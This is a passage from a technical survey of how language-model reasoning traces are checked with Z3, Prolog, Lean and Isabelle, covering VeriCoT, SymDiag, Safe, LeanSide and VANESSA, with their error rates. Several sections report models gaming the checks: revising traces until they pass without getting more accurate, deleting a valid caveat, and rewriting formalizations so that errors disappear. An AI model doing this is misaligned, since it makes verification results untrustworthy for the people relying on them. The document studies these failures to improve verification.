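Now suppose the second step is "Charlie is at most 15". Its formula is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 15. The contradiction check finds no contradiction, because the list has only a birth year and a living arrangement. The entailment check fails. The model then generates P₂, which together with F₁ limits Charlie's age to 18. Z3 finds a case where Charlie is 18, which makes F₁ and P₂ true and the step false, so the step does not follow and is ungrounded.

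*VeriCoT* gives a different outcome for this case, that the pipeline would report the step as inconsistent because P₂ contradicts it. The printed P₂ does not contradict it. It sets only an upper limit, and if Charlie were 10, then F₁, P₂ and the faulty step would all be true. A contradiction requires a lower limit as well, such as

∀x, y. age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1

which makes Charlie at least 17. Even this formula would produce the label "contradiction" only if it was on the list before the step, because the contradiction check comes before premise generation. VeriCoT rejects the step either way. But someone who sees "ungrounded" will look for missing support, when in fact the claim is false.

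The same thing happens in a real trace from ProofWriter. The text includes the facts that the mouse eats the tiger and that the rabbit eats the dog. In its second step, the model assumed that no animal eats another except the mouse eating the tiger. The text contradicts this, but VeriCoT labelled the step "ungrounded" because its contradiction check covers only the parts of the text that earlier steps have used, and no earlier step had added the rabbit and the dog to the list.

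### Premises made to order

Premise generation can also make an unsound step pass verification. In the faulty version of Charlie's trace, the model could generate "Charlie is at most 15 in 2023" as the missing premise. This premise is consistent with the list, which contains nothing about ages, and it entails the step. The step would therefore pass the Z3 check, and only the judge could still catch the error.

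In a published example that comes close to this, one step in answering a question about United States tax law is that Section 3306(c)(1) covers all agricultural labour. The model supports the step with the premise that anyone who performs agricultural labour is covered by that section, and labels this premise common sense. The premise and the main part of the step are the same formula, so Z3 confirms only that a statement follows from itself. It does not check whether the section covers all such labour, which is a question of law.

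Feng and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the premises that an LLM had generated. The judge found that the source text supported 96% of the premises attributed to it on ProofWriter, 87% on BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and 94% on SARA (questions about US tax law). On the same datasets, it rated 91%, 93% and 84% of the common-knowledge premises acceptable, respectively, but only about four in five of them necessary. Even if the LLM's ratings are accurate, a long trace can easily contain a bad premise. If each common-knowledge premise in a SARA trace independently had an 84% chance of being acceptable, three such premises would all be acceptable only about 59% of the time.

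*When the Chain Breaks* presents another 2026 pipeline, which combines logical validation with external fact-checking. The pipeline can therefore check factual claims against sources outside the language model, but there may be no such source for a rule that the model invents for a particular problem.

### What the pass rates measure

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 400 questions from ProofWriter, 340 from BioASQ and 367 from SARA. They compared it with three other methods that used the same model. The first, Explanation-Refiner, is an earlier pipeline that translates an explanation and revises it with feedback from a theorem prover. The second, a "direct" baseline, has the model sort the steps by type and write all the formulas at once. The third is VeriCoT without generated premises. The pass rate in the table is the share of traces that a method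 approves.

| Method | ProofWriter: pass rate / precision | BioASQ: pass rate / precision | SARA: pass rate / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | 45.2% / 94.1% | 25.3% / 84.3% | 15.2% / 87.0% |
| VeriCoT without generated premises | 3.3% / 100% | 2.9% / 57.1% | 0.6% / 50.0% |
| Direct translation | 10.0% / 96.1% | 5.9% / 72.2% | 4.8% / 94.1% |
| Explanation-Refiner | 14.8% / 83.3% | 1.5% / 80.0% | 6.8% / 92.0% |

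"Precision" here means the share of approved traces whose final answer is right, which differs from its meaning in the first section. Nobody labelled the steps, so the table does not show how many approved steps are sound or how many rejected ones are unsound. A trace with a right answer and two bad steps, like the one about Mara, would raise this precision if VeriCoT approved it.

VeriCoT's approval predicts a right answer if approved traces are right more often than all traces, approved or not. The accuracy of all traces was 75.8% on ProofWriter, 81.4% on BioASQ and 80.0% on SARA. On ProofWriter, VeriCoT approved about 181 traces, of which about 170 had the right answer, compared with about 137 expected from the same number picked at random. On BioASQ, it approved about 86 traces, with only two or three more right answers than expected from a random pick. On SARA, it approved about 56,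 with about four more. The gains on BioASQ and SARA are so small that they could easily be luck.

Rejection is a weak sign of a wrong answer. Based on the published figures, about 61% of the rejected traces on ProofWriter, 80% on BioASQ and 79% on SARA had the right answer. Some of these traces surely contain unsound steps, but the share of false alarms is unknown because the steps are not labelled as sound or unsound.

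The ProofWriter result is more informative about false acceptances. Every question in this test has an answer that follows from the text, so a sound trace cannot end in a wrong answer. About 11 of the 181 traces that VeriCoT approved ended in one, and unless the dataset's labels are wrong, each of these contains an error that VeriCoT missed.

Most approvals depend on generated premises. Without them, the pass rate on ProofWriter falls from 45.2% to 3.3%, although the two versions also check certain steps differently. On SARA, the version without generated premises approved only two traces, one of which had the right answer, so its precision is 50%.

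Feng and colleagues also returned the errors to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. The pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA. The model mostly got better at writing traces that pass. In the tax example, VeriCoT had rejected a reasonable caveat that there "might be" jurisdictional implications, because its logic cannot express a possibility. The trace passed once the model deleted the caveat.

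### Bad inference or bad translation

When Z3 rejects a formula, the error may be in the reasoning or in the translation. An example from BioASQ shows how hard it can be to tell which. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs, and the expected answer is yes. According to one passage in the source, these pores let through molecules "up to 1,000 Da" (daltons, a unit of molecular mass). According to another, Cx43 channels, which are made of one kind of connexin, are permeable to macromolecules. The conclusion in the trace was that connexin hemichannels let therapeutic macromolecules through.

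VeriCoT reported a contradiction. The model had translated the first passage as a strict limit for every connexin hemichannel, and had added from common knowledge that therapeutic macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 Da. The contradiction follows from these formulas, but the trace's conclusion agrees with the second passage. The error may come from reading a rough figure as a strict limit, or from the source itself.

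After revision the model produced a new trace, which VeriCoT approved. Its formulas include the following:

- If a molecule can enter a connexin hemichannel, it weighs at most 1,000 Da.
- Every macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 Da.
- Every macromolecule can enter every Cx43 channel.
- Every Cx43 channel is a connexin hemichannel.
- There is a Cx43 channel that can deliver drugs.

The formulas imply that any macromolecule can enter the Cx43 channel, and so weighs at most 1,000 Da, but also that it weighs more than 1,000 Da. They can therefore all be true only if no macromolecules exist. Z3 allows this because no formula asserts that one exists. The conflict from the first trace remains, but the new wording prevents the solver from finding it. The last formula also has a problem, because none of the printed premises entails that a Cx43 channel exists.

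A wrong translation can also turn an invalid step into a valid one. Suppose that the text is "Every caretaker has a key. Mara has a key" and the model concludes that Mara is a caretaker. The correct translation of the rule is

∀x (caretaker(x) → hasKey(x))

and Z3 finds a counterexample in which Mara has a key without being a caretaker. If the translator reverses the arrow, the rule becomes "everyone who has a key is a caretaker", and the step passes. Reversed conditionals are a known type of error. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists them beside wrong connectives, wrong quantifiers and added or dropped negations, all of which earlier researchers had found in translations by students or language models. When a model translates several statements together, it can also make one up or leave one out.

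Omissions mostly cause false alarms. In one of LINC's examples, the rule is that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4 left out that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge. In another, GPT-4 represented "Nazi German politician" by a single symbol, so the prover could not derive that the politician was German. Olausson and colleagues found that translations often lost information but rarely added false information. When GPT-4 with the prover answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly identified only 60% of the cases that were true or false, against 75% for chain of thought.

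VeriCoT's premise generation can fill this kind of gap by adding "Harry is a person". But the pipeline cannot distinguish gaps left by the translator from gaps left by the reasoner, so it tries to fill both. It should therefore reduce LINC's false alarms but increase false acceptances. Measuring that increase would require labelled steps.

Some researchers openly accept the risk of false alarms. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), one language model writes a proof about a computer program and another translates it into logic one step at a time, which keeps each translation short. The researchers inspected every translated step by hand and found that some errors came from steps that only divide a problem into cases, such as x > 4 and x ≤ 4. They kept the spurious warnings to avoid suppressing real ones. This was acceptable because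 a further check on the whole result still catches failures that a step's translation hides.

Formulas that do not run are easier to deal with, because the solver returns an error. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows a common practice of reporting separately how many translations run and how many of those lead to the right answer. These two rates can differ widely. Even proof assistants, which check a formula's form much more strictly, accept statements that are trivially true or have impossible conditions, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found for the language Lean.

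### Two encodings in SymDiag

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates every trace into two programs in Prolog, a language for logical rules, to try to separate translation errors from reasoning errors. For the first program, a language model translates the problem and the trace directly, giving each entity and relation a consistent name. For the second, it rewrites each step in a stricter form that makes the scope of every claim explicit, then translates the result. The rewriting is meant to expose assumptions that the original wording hides.

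A deterministic check first looks for formal errors, such as a relation that takes two arguments in one place and three in another. A component called the Self-Auditor then runs two tests. The first compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two programs and treats large differences as signs of a translation problem. The second looks for immediate contradictions and impossible types, and makes small changes to the formulas, such as renaming variables or relaxing a constraint as far as the text allows. If a failure disappears after such a change, the Self-Auditor attributes it to the translation.

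SymDiag then tests each remaining step. Let P be the premises and derived facts, C the constraints (such as "the number of keys is a whole number"), and φᵢ the claim of step i.

- Consistency: Pᵢ ∧ Cᵢ must be satisfiable. If it is not, the step has introduced a contradiction.
- Entailment: Pᵢ₋₁ ∧ Cᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬φᵢ must be unsatisfiable. This is the refutation test from the first section, and a failed test yields a counterexample.

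Plain Prolog treats everything it cannot derive as false. If the text leaves open whether Mara is a librarian, a simple Prolog program will treat the claim that she is one as false. The two tests have their usual meaning only if the generated program sets out the open possibilities explicitly, which gives the language model another chance to make a mistake.

For each failed step, SymDiag reports the type of error and the evidence, which may be a counterexample, a set of conflicting statements or a sign of a missing premise. It then prompts the original model to repair the step, or to rewrite everything from the first faulty step onwards if the error affects later steps.

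A trace passes if all its steps pass in at least one of the programs that the Self-Auditor has approved. This rule makes it less likely that a sound trace is rejected. If each translation has a 20% chance of making a valid step fail, and the two translations' errors are independent, only 4% of valid steps fail in both. But the rule also makes errors easier to miss. If each translation has a 5% chance of making an invalid step pass, the chance that the step passes in at least one is nearly 10%. The comparison between the two programs has to catch these cases before the solver runs.

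### Results on 240 traces

To test SymDiag, Cui and colleagues checked 240 traces by hand, 30 from each of eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general reasoning. The traces came from four open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, translated and audited the traces. A trace counted as "faithful" if its answer was right and it had no verifiable defect, and as "unfaithful" otherwise.

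SymDiag reached an overall F1 of 70.7. This is the usual F1 of precision and recall, applied to whole traces. It came out ahead of all four baselines on every dataset:

- matching the final answer against the correct one
- a vote among several LLM judges, all running on GPT-OSS-120B
- a reward model from Nvidia that gives the whole solution a score
- *LogicReward*, a method that checks steps with a theorem prover and was built to produce rewards for training.

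The lead was largest in logic and general reasoning and smaller in mathematics, where the baselines did relatively well.

SymDiag's win over answer matching is the most informative. Every trace with a wrong answer is unfaithful by definition, so answer matching makes mistakes only on flawed traces with right answers. To beat it, SymDiag must have caught some of these. An F1 of 70.7 is still modest, because labeling every trace positive would score 66.7 if half of the traces are positive. With 30 traces per dataset, each trace changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, so the results for single datasets are rough.

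Cui and colleagues also removed one component at a time. F1 fell most without the step-by-step solver tests. It also fell substantially without the Self-Auditor, because more translation faults then counted as reasoning errors, and it fell when they removed either of the two translations. When they replaced GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-OSS-20B, every method did worse, but SymDiag still did best.

In the repair experiment, the models revised their traces for up to four rounds. Accuracy rose faster and further with SymDiag's feedback than with any baseline's. Feedback from the LLM judges helped at first, but its effect soon levelled off. The errors SymDiag labelled also differed between models. The two smallest models often made arithmetic errors and left out premises, while GPT-OSS-20B made few arithmetic errors but more often invented rules or confused types of entities. If this holds for larger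 models, detectors will need to be good at finding invented premises, which a pipeline that generates its own premises does worst.

Feedback from the Self-Auditor raised the share of programs that passed its checks from 53.4% to 81.4% over three rounds. It is tempting to take this as a measure of better translation, but the breakdown does not support that:

| Outcome | Before auditing | After three rounds |
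|---|---|---|
| Passed | 53.4% | 81.4% |
| Syntax error | 20.1% | near 0% |
| Failure while running | 5.5% | below 1% |
| Failed on logical grounds | about 21% | about 18% |

The last row is the remainder after subtraction. The "translation errors" that Cui and colleagues report are syntax errors, meaning programs that Prolog cannot read, and repairing them accounts for most of the gain. The share that failed on logical grounds barely changed. They attribute the remaining failures to logic rather than translation noise, but a program that runs and misstates the text would be counted in the same row.

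### When two translations agree

Cui and colleagues treat disagreement between the two programs as a sign of a translation problem. Agreement is a sign of a correct translation only to the extent that the two translations fail independently, and in SymDiag the same model writes both.

Suppose a language model translates each step twice, and each translation is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both translations are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%. Even if two wrong translations always agree, only 1 in 82 agreements is wrong, about 1.2%. But if the model tends to misread the same sentences each time, both translations might make the same mistake in 6% of cases and both be right in 86%. Then 6 in 92 agreements are wrong, so accepting only translations that agree reduces the error rate from 10% to about 6.5%, rather than to 1.2%.

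These numbers are invented, but there is direct evidence that errors by the same model are correlated. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang studied checks written by the same model that wrote the solution. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the checks accepted wrong solutions at a rate of 13.8%. The rate was 1.4% on the easiest problems and 30.8% on the hardest, where checks are most needed.

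Their remedy was to have a model from a different family write the check after reading only the problem, not the solution. When the checkers were strictly required to agree, the method accepted 171 of 498 answers, all of them correct. On competitions held after the models' training, it accepted only 3% to 12% of answers. The experiment tested final answers, whereas a model that translates steps has to read the trace. Even so, SymDiag could use different model families for its two encodings.

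SymDiag already has some of this independence, because the model that translates is usually from a different family than the one that reasoned. If Qwen3-8B reverses a conditional in its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B won't necessarily reverse it in the translation. But the same model produces both encodings and can mistranslate an ambiguous sentence the same way twice, so agreement between them doesn't prove the translation is correct. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either, because the second encoding is stricter by design and can differ from the first when both are defensible readings.

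The ablations show that the second encoding helps to sort traces, but they do not show that a translation is correct when the two encodings agree. To check this, people would have to compare the formulas with the sentences and count how often both encodings agree on a wrong meaning. The 240 labels do not provide that count because they apply to the traces.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the second opinion with fixed rules. A program derives the possible readings of an English sentence by linguistic analysis, then tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to one of them. It labels a matching formula "certified" and abstains when the test is inconclusive. For "Every caretaker has a key", a formula with the arrow reversed matches no reading, so the program labels it "not derivable". A language model's misreading cannot affect the derived readings, but their correctness depends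 on the linguistic rules, and the program can certify formulas only for sentences that those rules cover. The ProntoQA parser and VANESSA have the same trade-off, but *FOL-Proof* improves on them because it can abstain on a sentence it cannot handle instead of rejecting it.

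## Checking mathematical steps in proof assistants

Steps in mathematics often rely on facts about square roots, divisibility or limits, which a pipeline built on Z3 would have to add as premises each time. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle come with large libraries of these facts. A proof assistant is a program in which people or language models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small logical kernel checks every inference mechanically. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces this design back to a system built at Stanford. The kernel checks proofs the same way regardless of their source, so a language model can guess a proof and the kernel will reject it if it is wrong.

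### A step as a small theorem

In a finished formal proof, each step is a command that the proof assistant can run. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean's output on such proofs to mark the steps that are locally sound and the first one that fails. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) checks each step in a separate run. In each run, it inserts "sorry", a placeholder that makes Isabelle accept an unproved claim, into all the other steps.

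A sentence in a reasoning trace gives the kernel nothing to check until three things have happened:

1. A language model states the step as a small theorem. The relevant parts of the question and of earlier steps become hypotheses, and the step's claim becomes the conclusion.
2. A prover, often another language model, writes a proof.
3. The kernel accepts the proof.

Hu, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *StepProof*, do this in Isabelle one sentence at a time. One of their examples starts from 1 < x < 2 and has the sentence "Since x > 1, we know that √((x−1)²) = x − 1". It becomes:

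```
have h2: "sqrt((x - 1)^2) = x - 1" using h0 by simp
```

Here `have` introduces the claim, `using h0` cites the hypothesis 1 < x, and `by simp` calls Isabelle's simplifier to prove it.

A step in a formal proof must also fit the current goal. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a step can be true in isolation but unusable where it appears in the proof. Checking each step as a separate theorem doesn't test for this, so it accepts the true but unhelpful steps that Saparov and He call "misleading".

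### Dividing by x

Suppose a problem asks for all real numbers with x² = 3x, and the trace has the step "Dividing both sides by x gives x = 3". In Lean, the step is:

```
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x^2 = 3 * x) : x = 3
```

The first bracket declares x as a real number, the second names the hypothesis h, and the claim comes after the last colon.

A prover that follows the sentence will try the library's lemma for cancelling a common factor. This lemma derives a = c from a·b = c·b but requires a proof that b ≠ 0. Here b is x, and no hypothesis excludes zero, so Lean reports x ≠ 0, the condition the trace left out, as an unproved goal. No other proof can succeed either, because x = 0 satisfies the hypothesis but not the conclusion.

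The theorem becomes provable with one more hypothesis:

```
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x^2 = 3 * x) (hx : x ≠ 0) : x = 3
```

The translator may add the hypothesis that x is nonzero only if the text rules out zero, as it does when x is the side length of a square. Otherwise, the translator has invented a premise, and the proof hides the error that the check should have found.

Whether a proof assistant catches an unsound step also depends on which claim is formalized. For example, dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x gives x = 3 and loses the solution x = 0. Lean's library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so that every quotient has a value. This makes x²/x = x a theorem for all real x, including 0, while 3x/x = 3 fails at x = 0. A pipeline that formalized only the left-hand simplification, x²/x = x, would miss the error.

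### Proved, disproved, or no proof found

To disprove the step, a prover has to prove the negation of the whole theorem, which means finding a counterexample:

∃x ∈ ℝ. x² = 3x ∧ x ≠ 3

The step "if x² = 3x, then x = 3" is false because x = 0 is a counterexample. Negating only the conclusion would not work as a way to disprove it, because "if x² = 3x, then x ≠ 3" is also false, since 3 is a solution. A prover that tried only this negation could prove neither statement.

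| Outcome | What the kernel has accepted | What follows if the theorem matches the step |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | A proof of the theorem | The step is valid |
| Disproved | A proof of its negation | The step is invalid |
| No proof found | Nothing | The question is open |

The third outcome means only that the search stopped. The theorem may be false, it may be true but too hard for the prover, or the translator may have left out a hypothesis given in the text. More computing time cannot always resolve this, because no program can decide every statement in a language as expressive as Lean's.

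Hu and colleagues' results show that proof search often fails on correct steps. They ran StepProof on the reference solutions to GSM8K's word problems, which are correct. With the small model Llama 3 8B and up to ten attempts per failed step, it verified every step in 27.9% of the solutions and no steps in 50.5%. Treating every failure as an error would have meant rejecting 72% of these correct solutions. The model was weak and had only Isabelle's basic library, but no prover can verify a sentence that makes no claim, such as "Make sure you see why this is the case" in one number theory solution. Deleting such sentences and putting others in logical order raised the share of fully verified solutions from 6% to 12% on a set of 100 number theory problems.

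Failed checks remain ambiguous even with much stronger models. To collect labelled steps for training a neural verifier, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write proofs in which each sentence came with its own Lean step. The models did not see Lean's output, so they could not repair their mistakes. Claude Opus 5 then audited 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

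Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had a model classify each failure. When the model attributed a failure to the formalization, such as a lemma applied in the wrong form, the auditor judged the step sound in 77% to 93% of cases, and they removed these proofs from the dataset. But in each of the two largest classes that the model labeled as mathematical errors, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 steps sound. The auditor is a language model and may have missed errors, but probably not so many that a failed Lean step reliably indicates bad mathematics.

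### Safe and its four states

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, built a Lean checker for ordinary solutions written by language models. A model first splits the solution into steps. GPT-4o then receives the question, the earlier steps and the step to check, and either writes a Lean theorem or decides that none is needed. Its instructions require a theorem for every numerical operation, however simple. Lean checks the syntax, and GPT-4o gets up to three attempts. The prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters, then gets up to 16 attempts at a proof. Each step ends in one of four states:

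- no verification needed
- formalization failed
- proved
- formalized, but no proof found.

Safe has no state for "disproved" because it does not try to prove the negation. The step that divides by x would therefore have the same state as a true theorem that the prover failed to prove.

Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline on solutions by Llama 3.1 to 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset:

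| Result | Steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 25,017 | 57.3% |
| Formalized, no proof found | 5,792 | 13.3% |
| No formal statement | 12,843 | 29.4% |
| Total | 43,652 | 100% |

The prover thus succeeded on 81.2% of the theorems it received. However, GPT-4o-mini compared the theorems with the original steps and rated 18.6% of them a poor match. Even a good match can leave the hardest part of a step unchecked. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step says that it originally cost $36. The theorem has the hypothesis

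sale_price = 0.4 × original_price

and Lean confirms that the original price is 36. But it was GPT-4o that turned "60% off" into a factor of 0.4. Had it written 0.6, Lean would have had no way of knowing.

The experiment had no labels for whether each step was valid, so it does not measure error detection directly. The closest measure is how often a step came from a solution with the right final answer, which was 56.7% for proved steps and 40.4% for steps with no proof. A failed proof search is therefore only weak evidence that the solution's answer is wrong.

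Safe gets more out of the states by combining them. A small neural network reads the sequence of states for a whole solution and outputs a score, which Safe multiplies with the score from a process reward model. Liu and colleagues tested it on answer selection, where a model writes five solutions to each problem and the method picks one. These are the percentages of right answers on MATH-500:

| Selection method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath 7B |
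|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Lean states alone | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best single reward model | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of reward models | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| At least one of five is right | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The Lean states alone do worse than the best reward model, which reads the text. Adding them to a reward model helps, but so does adding a second reward model. Safe beats the best pair of reward models by 2.3 points for DeepSeekMath and by less than one point for the others. For Llama 3.1, the difference is about two problems out of 500. Safe also needs four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model.

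### Prover output as feedback

When Lean rejects a formalization, it returns an error message that a model can use to revise its code. *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses this feedback. GPT-4o formalizes a solution step by step, and the result is "verified" if Lean accepts every step, "false" if Lean refutes one, and "error" if the code does not run. After an error, GPT-4o revises the code up to five times. These revisions raised the share of runnable formalizations from 60% to 87%. The published algorithm has no separate attempt to prove a negation, so "false" does not necessarily mean "disproved" as defined in the table above.

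To test the verdicts, Leang and colleagues labelled 54 solutions by hand. Their method accepted 32 of 35 right solutions and 5 of 19 wrong ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, used as an LLM judge, accepted 25 of 32 right solutions and 12 of 22 wrong ones. The numbers of right and wrong solutions should be the same for both methods, so at least one set of figures contains a mistake. The sample is also small. The kernel does not accept bad proofs, so unless the human labels are wrong, their method accepted the five wrong solutions because translating them into formal language removed the errors.

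Lean's verdicts then determined how each solution was used in training. If Lean verified two solutions to the same question, the model was trained to imitate both. If it verified only one, the model was trained to prefer that one. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 82.4% to 83.8%. Imitation alone did not help, and training on only the verified solutions (81.6%) was hardly better than training on only the rejected ones (80.9%).

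*LogicReward* applies the idea to logic questions and natural language inference, with Isabelle as the prover. Half of a step's score depends on how closely its premises resemble the given text. The other half is 1 if Isabelle proves the inference and 0 if the formalization is well formed but the proof fails. If the syntax is invalid, this half is the average probability that the model assigned to the words of the step. A valid step can therefore get 0 on this half because Isabelle finds no proof, while a step that Isabelle cannot parse may get 0.9.

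The researchers examined 300 instances and found that some valid inferences were rejected only because they left an assumption unstated. Their pipeline therefore has a language model add such assumptions, for example that "Dad" and "Father" mean the same. For some responses, it also revises the assumptions using Isabelle's error messages until the step passes or the attempts run out. These generated assumptions carry the same risk of false acceptances as VeriCoT's generated premises.

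A score used for training only has to rank good responses above bad ones, and even a noisy score can do that. Training on the best- and worst-scoring responses raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 60.4% to 71.4%, compared with 66.0% with a process reward model and 60.2% with an LLM judge. Much of this lead may come from access to the correct answers, because half of the total score depends on whether the final answer is right. When none of the methods could use the correct answers, the lead over the process reward model was only 2 points. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) proposes making translation easier by training the model to write its steps in a structured form that a prover can check.

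### What stronger provers change

Provers have improved greatly since Safe's experiments, so a failed proof search is now stronger evidence that a step is invalid. Suppose that 90 of 100 steps are valid and that every theorem matches its step. A prover that succeeds on 80% of the valid steps fails on 18 of them and on all 10 invalid ones, so only 36% of its failures are invalid steps. At a success rate of 98%, it fails on about 2 valid steps, and 85% of its failures are invalid steps. A strong prover can also try to prove the negation of each theorem it fails to prove, which should turn many of these failures into disproofs.

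Suppose the translator turns 5% of the valid steps into false theorems. Even a perfect prover would fail on these 4.5 steps, and only 69% of its failures would be real errors. Trying to prove the negation would not help, because the prover would correctly disprove the wrong theorem.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for checking students' linear algebra proofs in Lean. Experts judged 1,038 steps correct and 117 wrong, then compared each step with its Lean translation. The translation was unfaithful for 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the wrong ones. Among the faithfully translated steps, the system rejected 40 correct ones and accepted one wrong one, which it had mistaken for a repetition of a known fact and never sent to the prover. By these counts, about 70% of the faithfully translated steps that the system rejected were actually wrong.

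The rate is higher for wrong steps because the model can correct a student's mistake while trying to make the Lean statement compile. For example, if a student forgets to transpose a matrix, the dimensions may no longer fit and the statement does not compile. The model then revises the statement until it compiles, which corrects the mistake, even though the model was instructed to preserve the meaning. A revision loop like the one Leang and colleagues use to get more formalizations to run can therefore also remove the errors that the check is meant to find.

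Translating a proof into Lean can also remove mistakes that would have compiled. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) altered single numbers, symbols or steps in correct proofs, for example changing "2x = 14" to "2x = 16". The seven models they tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly failed to carry changes in the proof over into Lean and often restored the original. Skill at proving theorems may contribute to this, since a model that can work out the proof can fill in the correct step.

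A stronger prover can also make a checker more lenient. It can fill gaps in the trace, so a solution that jumps from the question to the answer in one step may pass because the answer does follow. Guo and colleagues warn the student about such jumps when the proof of one step needs more than one of the intermediate results that the course expects. A strong prover is also more likely to prove a step from contradictory hypotheses, so the hypotheses need the same consistency check as with Z3.

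In an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), Ono and Zhang describe AxiomProver, a system that formalizes and proves research mathematics. It outputs one file with the formal statement of the problem and another with the proof. Lean can check that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the mathematician's English.

People or language models still have to make that comparison. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its proving agent to decide early what kind of number each variable is and what "nonzero" covers. It also calls for a blind back-translation, in which a model that has seen only the Lean file restates the file's claim in plain English. For the second version of the division step, the result would be "if x is a real number other than 0 and x² = 3x, then x = 3". A reader who compares this with the trace can see that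 "other than 0" was added.

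## Limiting the neural part to small decisions

One way to reduce the risk of translation errors is to use fixed rules to split the sentences and build the proof. The language model then answers only narrow questions that the rules cannot settle, such as whether one short sentence implies another.

### From a verdict to an implication

VANESSA's neuro-symbolic mode works this way. Where the fully symbolic mode requires identical wording, this mode gives pairs of atoms to a model for natural language inference (NLI). Each verdict on a pair A, B has a fixed effect:

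- "Entailment" adds the formula A ⇒ B.
- "Contradiction" adds the formula A ⇒ ¬B.
- "Neutral" adds nothing.

Sadeddine and Suchanek tried both a version of DeBERTa trained for NLI and a prompted Llama 3 8B in this role. They instructed Llama 3 to answer "neutral" unless it is absolutely confident. One of the ten examples in the prompt shows that "Alice changes often" entails "Alice change often", so that the model ignores the wrong verb endings VANESSA produces when it fills in names.

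Their main example is about video games. According to the text, a game selected into the Top List was acclaimed by the critics or sold a million units. *Legend of Zelda* is in the Top List, and the critics did not acclaim it. With the name filled in, the formulas are:

- (Zelda is a game ∧ Zelda is selected into the Top List) ⇒ (Zelda was acclaimed by the critics ∨ Zelda sold 1m units)
- The game Zelda is in the Top List
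- ¬(Zelda was acclaimed by the critics)

The fully symbolic mode gets stuck here because no fact contains the words "is selected into the Top List". Suppose the NLI model judges that "The game Zelda is in the Top List" entails both "Zelda is a game" and "Zelda is selected into the Top List". VANESSA adds two implications, and the solver can finish:

1. The fact and the two new implications give both conditions of the rule.
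2. The rule gives "Zelda was acclaimed by the critics or Zelda sold 1m units".
3. The critics did not acclaim it, so Zelda sold 1m units.

This proof requires "is in the Top List" to entail "is selected into the Top List", which holds only if selection is the only way onto the list. Sadeddine and Suchanek describe the check in the opposite direction, as whether a game selected into the list is in it. That entailment is easier to accept, but it would not let the rule apply.

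### Why VANESSA does not test every pair

A step with eight atoms has 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs. If the model had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting an entailment for each pair, the step would have a 43% chance of receiving at least one false implication.

A false implication can also bypass a rule. Take two premises:

- Mara passed the exam ⇒ Mara is a librarian
- Mara works at the library desk

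If the model predicts that working at the desk entails being a librarian, the solver can prove that Mara is a librarian without proving that she passed the exam, which the rule requires.

VANESSA therefore chooses pairs by position. Atoms before an arrow are "left", atoms after it are "right", and atoms from a formula without an arrow count as both. VANESSA also keeps the premises separate from the conclusion. It tests for entailment between:

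- a right atom of a premise and a left atom of a premise, so that a fact or the result of one rule can meet the condition of another
- a left atom of the conclusion and a left atom of a premise, so that the "if" part of a conclusion can meet a rule's condition
- a right atom of a premise and a right atom of the conclusion, so that a result can match the conclusion in other words.

Four more kinds of pair involve contradictions or negated atoms. The solver needs these pairs for arguments such as "if A then B; not B; therefore not A".

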